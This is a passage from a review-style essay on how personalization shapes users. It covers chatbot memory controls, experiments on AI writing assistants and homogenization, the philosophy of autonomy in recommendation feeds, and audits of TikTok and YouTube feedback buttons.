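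In interviews for *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), people who used chatbots for emotional support disagreed about memory. One wanted the chatbot to preserve everything, while another wanted to temporarily block certain memories because what people are ready to hear changes with their emotional state. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) asked users how they behave when an assistant creates or updates a memory. Such interviews can reveal users' tactics, but not how common those tactics are.

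Chat records can't show whether people withhold things from an assistant that remembers, because the records don't include what a person decided not to mention. Researchers could test this by varying only what people believe, as in Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment. They could tell a random half of participants that an assistant will remember the conversation, tell the rest that it won't, and compare what the two groups disclose.

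Those beliefs may often be wrong, because the controls are complicated. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the original chat in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. If ChatGPT stops mentioning the divorce, a user may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it no longer has the information.

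*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) found that removing a fact from ChatGPT's saved memories and asking the model to forget it still left the fact in the chat where it had first come up. Deleting the message that contained the fact wasn't enough either, because the assistant's later replies still included information from that message.

The rules for removing remembered information also differ between assistants. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they don't want Gemini to use something in it. In Claude, a memory can outlast the chat it came from, so the user has to delete the memory separately, as Anthropic explains in *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Someone who switches from Gemini to Claude and still deletes only the chat could leave behind the information they meant to remove.

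In late August 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT's temporary chats use existing memories, as Zahn (2026) reports in *ChatGPT: Temporary chat can now use your saved memories*. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users who don't want this have to choose "Unpersonalized" before they send the first message. That is sensible when asking for a second opinion on a quarrel, since it keeps memories from influencing the answer, but it can't undo what the model learned in training. Even without any context, the five models that Jain and colleagues tested found no fault with the user in 30 to 73 percent of their answers.

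## What personalization does to writing and creative work

AI writing tools suggest words, sentences and arguments that people then send or publish under their own names. If everyone gets the same suggestions, a text could feel less like the writer's own, and different writers could sound alike. In one recent experiment, personalization made texts feel even less like the writers' own, though it seems an obvious remedy for both problems.

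### Essays written from highlights

Qin and colleagues gave people two articles from *The New York Times* that took opposite sides on a subject such as vaping or assisted suicide. Participants could highlight passages as they read. They then wrote an essay of 350 to 500 words arguing for a position. While writing, they could fill in templates to ask GPT-4.1 for help, such as finding reasons in the reading that supported their claim, and could insert its suggestions into the essay.

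For 24 people, the AI drew only on the passages they had highlighted, while for the other 22 it drew on both articles in full, whatever they had highlighted. The researchers told each group how its version worked, and excluded four other people who were unsure or mistaken about this afterwards.

| Average per person | AI used their highlights | AI used the full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reading highlighted | 45% | 5% |
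| Time spent reading | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Edits to the essay | 588 | 1,847 |
| Length of the essay | 415 words | 515 words |
| Share of the essay left as the AI wrote it | 92% | 71% |
| Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Marking 45 percent of an article does little to pick out what matters, which is the usual purpose of highlighting. Qin and colleagues conclude that highlighting became a way of "feeding the AI", with people marking passages to give it enough material rather than to understand the articles better. Within the highlights group, those who marked more of the text accepted a larger share of the AI's suggestions (a correlation of 0.51) and felt less ownership of the essay (−0.45). In the other group, those who marked more made more edits (0.47).

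Based on a rough calculation from the averages, essays in both groups contained about the same amount of unaltered AI text, roughly 380 words in the highlights group and 370 in the other. The rest of the essay came to about 30 words in the highlights group and 150 in the other. So personalization hardly increased the amount of AI text, but people added much less to it.

This also explains much of the gap in edits, because the software counted every addition as an edit. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of accepted AI words they later revised.

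### Was it personalization?

The AI in the highlights group had access only to what its user had marked, so it made sense to mark a lot. Qin and colleagues considered letting the AI read everything and prioritize the highlights, but they worried that participants would then not bother to highlight. Their design avoided that problem, but it compares an AI that people have to supply with material to one that already has it. Some of the difference in highlighting follows directly from that restriction on access.

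Participants also knew that their highlights shaped the suggestions. Like the listeners who pressed "like" more often after reading that likes counted, they were acting strategically, and in this case their belief about the system was correct. People who didn't know might have highlighted as usual, received thinner suggestions and written more themselves. The researchers inferred the strategic motive from logs and ratings, which are also consistent with a more favorable explanation. The highlights group spent three minutes longer on the articles, and some of them may have been reading more carefully because their choices now affected the suggestions.

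The study was small, with 46 people, but the gaps of about one point in autonomy and ownership are large enough to take seriously. The correlations are less reliable, because with 48 examined across the two groups, two or three would probably look significant by chance. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the AI's output matched their ideas, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

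Choosing sources is also just one way to personalize a writing tool. In the experiment, it determined which facts the AI could use but didn't make the suggestions sound more like the writer. Perhaps people felt they had done their part by selecting the material and let the AI do the rest, or perhaps the suggestions already covered what they wanted to say. The experiment is a good warning about tools that reduce reading to picking material for an AI, but it is much weaker evidence about tools that learn how a person writes.

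### Suggestions from a shared model

Much of the evidence that AI changes people's writing comes from tools with no personalization. For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had 109 people each write captions for 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. For four photographs the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it showed none, and for four it showed them only when the software was fairly confident.

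Captions written with constant suggestions averaged 13.9 words, compared with 14.6 without suggestions. They also contained about one fewer word that the software would have failed to predict. A writer might type "man" instead of "baseball player", or leave "green" out of "green tennis court" because the keyboard offered "tennis" first.

The suggestions also had benefits. Of the 436 captions written with constant suggestions, 24 contained uncorrected typos, compared with 73 of the 436 written without suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, people chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with none 20 times.

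Ontañón and Zhu cite this result as an example of a self-reinforcing loop, but the experiment shows only half of one. The keyboard used the same model for everyone and did not learn from the captions, so accepting its predictions couldn't strengthen them. A keyboard that learns from its owner would complete the loop, because it would treat every accepted "man" as evidence that the owner likes the word.

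A shared model can also pull people towards the habits of another culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Everyone wrote short pieces in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

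When the writers used AI, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right for 90.6 percent of the texts written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the emails, which mentioned no dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing more than the reverse, although both shifts were small.

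The content also changed. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and setting off firecrackers for at least four days. Another who wrote with AI described family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

The significance tests make these results look more certain than they are. They treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each text appears in dozens of pairs and only 118 people took part. Still, the direction of the shift fits what the AI was suggesting. With AI, Indian participants also used a wider range of words in each text, which brought them up to the American level, even though the collection of texts became less varied. This complicates the usual picture of homogenization as a loss of vocabulary.

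GPT-4o received the topic and the text typed so far, but no information about the writer. It adapted once the text mentioned something Indian. A personalized version could suggest Diwali from the start, which would suit many Indian users better. But if it relied on nationality alone, it would be wrong about some users, since three of 24 Indians chose Christmas without any help from AI.

### Better stories that are more alike

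A tool can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more similar. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

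Stories by people who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story seemed. The gains went mostly to people who had done poorly on a creativity test beforehand. The most creative writers did well with or without AI.

The stories also resembled one another more. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. They describe this as a kind of social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

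The 0.87-point difference is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories, which all scored around 90. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) misreports this as a 10.7 percent rise in similarity, when the score rose by about 1 percent.

Wan and Kalman's main contribution is a modified repeat of the experiment. Doshi and Hauser's writers had all received ideas from the same model, given the same instructions each time. Wan and Kalman suspected this was the problem, so they created ten AI personas with different backgrounds and tastes. One was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loved comedy and produced plots about inflatable balloon animals. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91 for 30 plots produced with one of the original instructions. They then offered writers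 plots drawn at random from all ten personas.

| Change in similarity compared with no AI | Doshi and Hauser | Wan and Kalman |
|---|---|---|
| One AI idea | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five AI ideas | +0.72 | −0.36 |
| Number of stories | 293 | 97 |

Neither decrease in the second study is statistically significant. Although the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval for one idea (roughly −1.5 to +0.5) excludes an increase as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found. Wan and Kalman also found significantly more variety with one AI idea than with none in one analysis (p = 0.019), but no significant difference between the groups in a more cautious analysis (p = 0.10). The evidence that varied ideas prevent homogenization is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase variety.

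The new study would be stronger if it had included a group that received ideas from a single set of instructions. Without one, differences in participants or procedure between the two experiments could account for part of the change. Wan and Kalman also analysed the stories' similarity and vocabulary but not readers' opinions of them, so it isn't clear whether varied ideas improve individual stories as much as the original ideas did.

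Writers got the personas at random, so this wasn't personalization. Still, the personas suggest that AI assistance homogenizes work less when people receive different suggestions, and a personalized tool might provide different suggestions as a side effect. It could also narrow each writer's range while keeping writers distinct, much as Spotify's podcast recommendations did with listeners.

Other researchers look for a remedy in how people and AI share the work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats homogenization as depending on where in an AI-driven writing process the human contributes. Homogenization may matter outside the laboratory too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which the use of language models left the core content the same but made the texts more alike. The same paper says that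 controlled studies give the homogenization claim "partial support", which seems about right given Wan and Kalman's result.

### Tools that learn a writer's style

A tool that imitates its user should in principle avoid the stock phrases of a model shared by many users. *PersonaMail* (2026) applies this idea to email, where generic assistance can remove a writer's casualness, humour and cultural references. *GhostWriter* (2024) describes a more general editor that keeps a written description of the user's tone, voice, word choice, and sentence and paragraph structure. Users can read and rewrite the description, stop the software from updating it, and mark passages they like or dislike.

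Eighteen employees of a large technology company tried GhostWriter, a personalized writing editor. They gave some of their highest survey scores to feeling in control, but ownership averaged 3.44 out of 5, one of the lowest. Qin and colleagues cite GhostWriter as an example of personalization that fosters a sense of ownership, but the study can't support that because nobody used a generic editor for comparison. The study also wasn't mainly about people's own voices. In the first task, participants had to match the style of a client's travel blog, and in the second they could bring a sample by any writer they wanted to imitate.

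GhostWriter could also create a self-reinforcing loop. It updates its description of the user from the current document, which may include paragraphs it wrote. If a writer accepts a paragraph that is slightly too cheerful, the description may become more cheerful, and so may the next suggestion. Writers can prevent this by locking the description, but only if they notice the problem.

Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared personalized and non-personalized writing tools in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*. Nineteen professional writers used two versions of GPT-4, only one of which had samples of their writing, and were told afterwards how the versions differed. They liked the personalized tool, but for them authenticity had more to do with the process of writing than with how the words sounded, and they wanted tools that would help them grow as writers. Qin and colleagues report that the writers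 also saw a danger in relying on such a tool too much.

Hwang and colleagues then showed samples to 30 keen readers, who couldn't tell AI-assisted writing from work the writers had done alone, whether or not the AI was personalized. This might reassure an author who worries that readers will detect the AI's help, but it doesn't show that the writing kept the author's voice. A better test could be to ask readers who know an author's work well to pick out that author's passages from a mixed set.

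The most direct recent comparison is *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), in which 176 people wrote three professional texts: an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", whom the software presented as a writing coach. Half the participants first supplied a writing sample. GPT-4o reduced it to five characteristics, such as tone and formality, and used these to tailor its suggestions, each at most one sentence long.

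On a seven-point scale, people felt about 1 point less ownership of the proposal, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter, than of the email. Part of the difference may come from the type of text, since people might feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email even without AI. The effect of personalization is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned it at random. Personalization raised ownership by 0.43 points and the share of AI text by 5 percentage points, while rated quality hardly changed.

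People in the personalized group thus felt that the text was more theirs even though the AI had written more of it. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that well-matched suggestions act as an extension of the writer's voice. They may be right, but people can feel that a text is theirs without it being distinctive. The paper quotes "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset" as typical of the generic suggestions, but one of its personalized examples, "it resonates with my passion for pushing boundaries", could also have come from almost anyone.

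People who have provided a writing sample may also feel more ownership because they expect the suggestions to sound like them. Researchers can test for this by giving some participants a tool that is falsely described as personalized. Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier study that made this comparison and take its results as a sign that personalization may add little to ownership.

Qin and colleagues found that personalization lowered ownership by 1.1 points, while Zhang and colleagues found that it raised ownership by 0.43. The results are compatible because the tools were so different. Qin's tool tailored the content, which people had to keep supplying, and its suggestions made up most of the essay. Zhang's tool tailored the style from a single sample and suggested one sentence at a time, and AI text made up only about 30 percent of what people submitted. Nobody has yet varied these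 features separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### Keeping writers different from one another

Unlike ownership, which concerns one writer at a time, homogenization concerns the differences between writers. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) studies these differences with a mathematical model of writers who repeatedly use AI. The model separates two choices: whether the writers share one AI or each have a personalized one, and whether the AI learns from what they write. A simpler example with invented numbers shows why both choices matter.

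Suppose one writer's sentences average 10 words and another's average 30. A shared AI suggests 20-word sentences to both, and each writer takes 30 percent of their sentences from it. The first writer's average rises to 13 words and the second's falls to 27, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 words to 14.

Suppose a personalized AI captures half of what makes each writer different and suggests sentences of 15 and 25 words. The writers like these suggestions better and accept 35 percent of them, as they might given Zhang and colleagues' results. The gap is then 16.5 words, smaller than without AI but larger than with the shared AI. If the AI captured only a tenth of what makes each writer different and the writers still accepted 35 percent, the gap would be 13.7 words. Weak personalization can therefore homogenize writing slightly more than no personalization, because people accept more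 of the suggestions.

If the AI keeps updating its model of each writer from their finished texts, its own sentences will be mixed in with the writer's. The gap then falls a little further, to 15.8 words, and stays there as long as the writers' own sentences don't change. But if they start to write like their latest finished text, the gap shrinks by 17.5 percent with every text, to 7.6 words after five.

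The most important unknown is therefore whether these tools change how people write without them. The experiments described here measured only what people wrote while using the tool. Researchers could find out by collecting unaided writing from people before and after they use either a shared or a personalized tool for several months.

Matching each writer's style also does little to make their ideas more varied. Two people who ask for a story about another planet could receive the same plot, one in short, dry sentences and the other in long, excited ones. To prevent the convergence that Doshi and Hauser found, a tool would have to vary the ideas it suggests as well as their wording.

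### Songs made to avoid an early skip

Artists can adapt their work to a recommender without using AI to make it. Musicians are often said to shorten their introductions now, or open with the chorus, so that streaming listeners don't skip the song. They would have good reason to do this if the service treated early skips as a sign of dislike.

Suppose 1,000 people hear a song with a slow opening. In the first 30 seconds, 400 skip it, but 300 of those who stay save it to their library. If the song opened with the chorus, only 200 people would skip it, but 200 would save it. A service that ranked songs by early skips would promote the second version, even though more people would save the first.

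Personalization could ease this pressure. If fans of slow, atmospheric music rarely skip the first version, a service with good user models can recommend it to them and ignore everybody else's impatience. But the service first has to discover who those fans are, and it may do this by trying a new song on a mixed audience. Unknown musicians would then have more reason to hurry than established ones, whose listeners the service already knows.

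If a streaming service recommends a song less when listeners skip it early, musicians have a reason to prevent early skips, but the evidence usually offered that they respond to this incentive is circumstantial. If hit songs have shorter introductions than they used to, the cause could be fashion or a change in which genres are popular. Radio stations also had reason to want songs that caught the listener quickly. And if a service pays only for plays that last beyond some minimum time, musicians would want to prevent early skips even if nobody used its recommendations. Interviews could establish that some musicians write with skips in mind, but not how many do or how much it changes their songs. A better test would compare what the same artists released before and after a service changed how much early skips counted, using artists with few listeners on that service as a control group.

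## What personalization does to autonomy, and what controls restore

Evidence that personalization influences people doesn't settle whether it harms their autonomy, because people can be glad of how a feed has changed them. In a passage that Ontañón and Zhu quote, Jarno Koponen argued that personalization does harm autonomy, because opaque algorithms decide for people and "reduce the amount of visible choices, thus restricting your personal agency".

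A service with ten million videos can fit only a few on a screen, so it hides almost all of them whatever method it uses to choose. Fewer visible choices therefore don't by themselves mean less agency. Personalization reduces agency only if the personalized selection leaves people less able to govern their own lives than some other selection would.

Autonomy can mean having options, endorsing one's own desires, being free of hidden influence, or feeling in control. A personalized feed can improve one of these while damaging another.

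### One viewer and several accounts of autonomy

Suppose Ruth joins a video app to watch cooking videos. She pauses on a few clips about losing weight, the app shows her more, and three months later she watches them for an hour every evening. Cooking videos have almost disappeared from her feed, though she could still find thousands by searching.

*Autonomy and Algorithms* (Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues, 2025) sorts accounts of autonomy into three groups: freedom of choice, authenticity and responsiveness to reasons. Freedom of choice can mean that nobody stops a person from acting, and by that standard Ruth is free. It can also mean that she has alternatives to choose from, which is harder to judge. Koponen would count what is on her screen, which is nearly all weight loss. Counting everything she could search for, as a defender of the app would, seems too generous, because people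 rarely search for things they have forgotten or never heard of.

Authenticity means that the desires a person acts on are their own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that free will depends on whether people endorse the desires they act on, and Gerald Dworkin adapted the idea into an account of autonomy. By this account, Ruth governs herself during that hour if she is glad to be interested in the clips, but not if she watches them while wishing she didn't want to, even though she picks every clip.

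But the app may have produced Ruth's gladness too. After three months of clips about discipline, she may believe that she ought to want to watch them. Rydenfelt and colleagues describe John Christman's proposal for handling this problem, which considers how the desire developed. On his account, Ruth's desire is her own if she was able to reflect on it as it grew, and to encourage or resist it.

Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes a related problem. People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Their contentment is then poor evidence that they are well off. If Ruth now says that cooking never interested her much, she may have adapted to a feed without it. Putting cooking videos back for a few weeks would help show whether she has. The comparison is imperfect because Ruth, unlike the fox, can get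 what her feed lacks by typing one word.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) are concerned with manipulation. As Rydenfelt and colleagues summarize their argument, online systems let companies use surveillance to find people's vulnerabilities, then exploit those vulnerabilities by covertly arranging people's choices. People then pursue ends they didn't choose, or act for reasons they don't recognize as their own. The argument applies to Ruth if the app's model has in effect detected her worries about her body and she doesn't know that the app counts her pauses on clips. If the company told her plainly and she understood, the same feed would no longer be covert, though it might still be bad for her.

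Karen Yeung's work on the "hypernudge" (2017) puts more weight on how the influence keeps changing. A nudge steers people without forbidding anything, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The fruit stays in the same place, so a customer can learn to look past it, but Ruth's feed changes in response to what she does. If she skips the diet recipes but watches the before-and-after clips, tomorrow's feed will have more of those clips. *Taking the person seriously*, a paper on personalization by reinforcement learning, similarly describes the aim as "adaptive control of human user environments". On this view, the feed is worrying even if Ruth knows roughly how it works and could easily refuse each suggestion.

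Responsiveness to reasons is probably the hardest standard for a designer to apply. Ruth is autonomous in this sense if learning that the diets were dangerous would make her stop. A feed would strengthen her autonomy by showing her such information and weaken it by never doing so. But somebody has to decide which reasons are good, and Rydenfelt and colleagues connect this to a long-standing debate about paternalism in journalism.

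The accounts disagree most clearly about two versions of Ruth.

| | She knows how the feed works but wishes she could stop | She doesn't know how it works and is glad of the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Can she watch something else? | Yes | Yes |
| Does she endorse her desire to watch? | No | Yes |
| Is she free of hidden influence? | Yes | No |
| Does she feel in control? | Probably not | Probably |

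If Ruth wants to stop watching the clips, she needs a way to keep them off her screen on evenings when they tempt her. An explanation of the algorithm would not help her. She does need the explanation if she is happy with the habit, though she may not welcome it.

Feeling in control is the easiest of the four to measure, but it can be a poor guide to the others. *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 557 business students in which detailed explanations of an AI's recommendations lowered the students' sense of autonomy. They were making decisions for an organization, not browsing a feed, so the result may not apply to feeds. But an explanation could plausibly remove a hidden influence and still leave someone feeling more constrained, because they have now noticed it.

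### Replies to the charge

Every environment shapes taste. Ruth's interest in cooking may have come from a parent or a television programme. Feminist critics have objected that traditional ideals of autonomy overlook how relationships form a person's view of themselves. Rydenfelt and colleagues raise a similar problem for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, which seems to allow any influence on a person's reflection to count as manipulation, in which case nobody would be autonomous.

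This reply rebuts the claim that influence by itself takes away autonomy, but some influences are worse than others. A television programme doesn't change overnight because one viewer lingered on a scene. Its viewers also all see the same thing, so they can discuss it and complain together. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that personalization makes this harder, because people each struggle with the limits of their own version and have trouble seeing what they have in common. The app may be showing weight-loss clips to thousands of people who paused on one, but Ruth sees only the clips it shows her.

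Filtering also frees attention. Reading 10,000 headlines at two seconds each would take about five and a half hours. A filter that cuts them to 20 removes 9,980 visible choices, but most readers would feel freer, so Koponen's inference doesn't hold in general. But the benefit depends on the user model being roughly right. The viewer whom Netflix wrongly classes as a science-fiction fan also saves time by never seeing documentaries, and can't tell from the screen that they are missing.

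A more ambitious reply is that personalization can increase self-determination if users control it. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) list autonomy among the benefits of language models that learn from each person's feedback. Developers were already fitting their models to the preferences of small groups of paid raters, typically fewer than 100 people, which Kirk and colleagues call a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project they cite, about 20 workers supplied 80 percent of the feedback. The alternative to personalization was therefore not a neutral model. Someone whose values differ from those workers' could gain control from a model that adapts to them.

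In Kirk and colleagues' framework, governments set restrictions that nobody can remove, companies can add their own, and each user personalizes the model within those bounds. Their list of risks includes bias reinforcement, over-reliance and profiling. Their paper is a taxonomy drawn from earlier literature, written before companies widely offered personalized models, so it supports the possibility that personalization increases self-determination but doesn't measure whether it does. Part of the benefit they describe is a "sense of ownership", which the writing experiments found can rise while the AI does more of the work.

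Rydenfelt and colleagues analysed 11 interviews with editors-in-chief and technologists at Finnish news organizations. The interviewees described news personalization as both helping and limiting their audience's autonomy, sometimes in the same sense of the word. The study didn't interview readers, who might see it differently.

### Steering a feed as freedom and as work

Many people already try to control their feeds by choosing what to click, skip or ignore. This looks like autonomy on Frankfurt's account. A listener who skips an enjoyable song to keep the queue varied is resisting a momentary desire to get a feed they would endorse. The feed's influence also isn't fully hidden from them, since they are acting on a theory of how it works.

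Gautam treats such adjustment as a burden that personalization places on people both when they use a system and when they train it. Gautam's example is a study of electronic health records in Denmark by Gyldenkærne and colleagues. An AI system meant to give personalized insights required clinicians to collect data in a new way, although their existing methods worked well enough for their own purposes. The clinicians couldn't refuse, so they devised workarounds. Kirk and colleagues also count the effort of giving feedback as a risk, and describe it as "a form of extractive volunteer labour".

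Sending the right signals usually takes little time. Ten taps a day at five seconds each add up to about five hours a year. The bigger loss is probably what people give up to send those signals, such as a song they wanted to hear or a cat video they were afraid to click on.

One way to tell agency from burden is to ask whether someone would keep trying to outwit the algorithm if a plain request worked just as well. A person who enjoys outwitting YouTube might, but the viewer who avoids cat videos would presumably ask for fewer of them and watch the good ones. That viewer is exercising agency, but only because the service offers no easier way to get what they want. A trustworthy algorithm, as Cen, Ilyas and Mądry define it, would make such avoidance unnecessary.

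### Telling the feed what to show

Platforms have recently made it much easier for users to ask for what they want to see. On October 13, 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could do this in ordinary language. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can type a request into a chatbot prompt, or add and remove topics on a list of their inferred interests. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

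Meta's Your Algorithm feature began on Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and reached the Feed and Explore pages in June 2026, according to *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). Meta uses large language models to interpret users' requests and says that recommendations can change within the same session.

Instagram lets people reset their recommendations. TikTok has keyword filters and a "Manage Topics" page for seeing more or less of a subject, though it tells users that the topic settings don't remove a subject completely. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) gives "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" as a request that is easier to say than to set in a menu. The request separates a source from a subject, which a "Not interested" button can't do.

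The topic list could matter as much as the chatbot. It shows people part of the user model, so Ruth might discover that the app lists weight loss among her topics and work out why. This would make the influence on her less hidden. But a list of readable topics may be only a rough summary of the patterns a recommender uses, and removing a topic might not remove everything the system has learned from it.

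A reset removes more, but it doesn't undo the feed's effect on the user. Instagram begins personalizing again from whatever the user does next. If three months of clips have given Ruth a lasting interest in weight loss, she may rebuild the same feed in an evening or two. A reset works better when Instagram has misjudged a user's interests than when the feed has changed them.

### When an instruction meets later behaviour

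Trattner, who researches news recommenders, imagines a person whose friend is having tests for a serious illness and who spends two weeks reading everything about it. The tests come back clear and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness. Asking it to stop should fix this, but the person might then read another such story a week later.

The effect of pressing "Not interested" depends on whether the system treats it as a rule or as one more piece of evidence. A hypothetical service keeps a score for each topic, adding 1 for every video watched to the end and subtracting 20 for every "Not interested". After three months, Ruth's score for weight loss is 60. One press lowers it to 40, so she still sees many weight-loss videos, and finishing 20 more brings the score back to 60. If the service treated the press as a rule, it would stop showing her those videos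 regardless of the score.

Trattner reports that Meta says it combines users' written instructions with its existing signals, so an instruction seems to work more like evidence than a rule. Meta doesn't say how much later behaviour it takes to outweigh an instruction.

There are reasons to let behaviour override stated preferences. People change their minds without updating their settings, and some requests are aspirations. If someone asks for economics lectures and then skips every one, the service probably learns more from the skipping than from the request. Exploration is another reason, since a service that never tests an exclusion can't discover that it is out of date.

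The argument is much weaker when someone has asked the service to help them resist a temptation. A person trying to stop gambling may ask not to be shown betting videos precisely because they expect to watch any that appear. If they watch one and the service responds with more, it is acting on the desire they wanted help resisting and overriding their request. On Frankfurt's account, the request is better evidence of what the person wants for themselves than the viewing is.

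Trattner suggests that services let people say which kind of request they are making. "Show less" can adapt to later behaviour, but a month's pause or an exclusion until further notice should hold until it ends or the user deliberately changes it. This seems right, because a person who has changed their mind can undo an exclusion in a few seconds, whereas a person who relapses may not be in a good position to reinstate one. Exclusions would still be difficult to apply, because a system has to decide, for example, whether a film about a footballer's gambling debts is a betting video. Any exclusion will block some things the person wanted to see and let through some they didn't.

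### Testing the buttons

In its documentation, TikTok advises people who want to curate their feed to "simply use and enjoy the app". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones to find out what else works. They ran five experiments each on cooking, fitness and sports betting.

Researchers used an account to search for one topic (cooking, sports betting or fitness) and watch 25 videos about it. They then went through 200 videos on the For You page, TikTok's main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Videos on the chosen topic made up 44.5 percent of the 200 for cooking, 44.5 percent for sports betting and 38 percent for fitness. On accounts where every video was skipped, the figures were 8.5 percent for cooking and 1.5 percent for each of the other two.

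The researchers then copied the account by replaying its viewing record to TikTok's servers under new accounts. The copies began with the same history on the For You page and differed only in what they did next. In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not interested." The last figure wasn't significantly different from the figure for accounts with no history of watching cooking.

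In the main experiments, the accounts showed disinterest in their topic for 200 videos. Some then went back to watching it, while others kept showing disinterest. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that went back to the topic was shown significantly more of it than one that didn't.

| Topic | "Not interested" reduced it more than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not interested" |
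|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore works, and its effect often lasts through some later viewing of the topic. But in a third of the runs, watching the topic again brought it back despite up to 200 videos' worth of earlier objections. The test may also have missed smaller returns, since by a rough calculation a rise from 4 videos in 200 to 12 wouldn't have been statistically significant.

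When a topic that a user has dismissed returns to their feed, whether that is a failure depends on the user. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want cooking videos back, but someone trying to give up betting wouldn't want to see betting again. TikTok would have the same record of both users pressing a button and later watching the topic, so it would help to let them say how long the dismissal should last.

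Real people are also less persistent than these automated accounts, which marked every video they recognized as being on the topic. Users may not know the button exists, since it is behind a long press or inside the "Share" menu. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict users who say the button does nothing, because a drop can be statistically significant and still be smaller than people expected. Even the figures for automated accounts may not last, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date.

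An older YouTube study, *Does this button work?* (2022), used real people and had bleaker results. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a tool that recorded their recommendations and let them reject videos. In a randomized experiment, the tool sent YouTube different kinds of feedback for different groups. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those a volunteer had rejected.

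| Feedback | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have got 100 unwanted recommendations would still get 89 after using "Not interested". One volunteer deleted from their history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week and what it did to her bones. Videos with almost the same title formula were still appearing three months later.

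YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented 11 percent of unwanted recommendations, while TikTok's cut a topic by 84 percent, but the studies measured different things. Mozilla's YouTube study counted any video similar to one a person had rejected, and someone who rejects one medical horror story may not object to all of them. Its volunteers rejected videos as they came across them, whereas the TikTok accounts repeatedly rejected a single topic. The companies' systems also differ, and YouTube may have improved its controls since 2022. Together, the studies suggest that a control can work well when someone uses it relentlessly but have little effect when they use it as most people would.

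No comparable audit covers Facebook's new controls yet. Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed time, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than a suitable baseline. Copied accounts would work well for this. A researcher could type "no weight-loss videos" on one, press "Not interested" on another and do nothing on a third, then watch the same few weight-loss clips on all three.

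### The right to a feed without profiling

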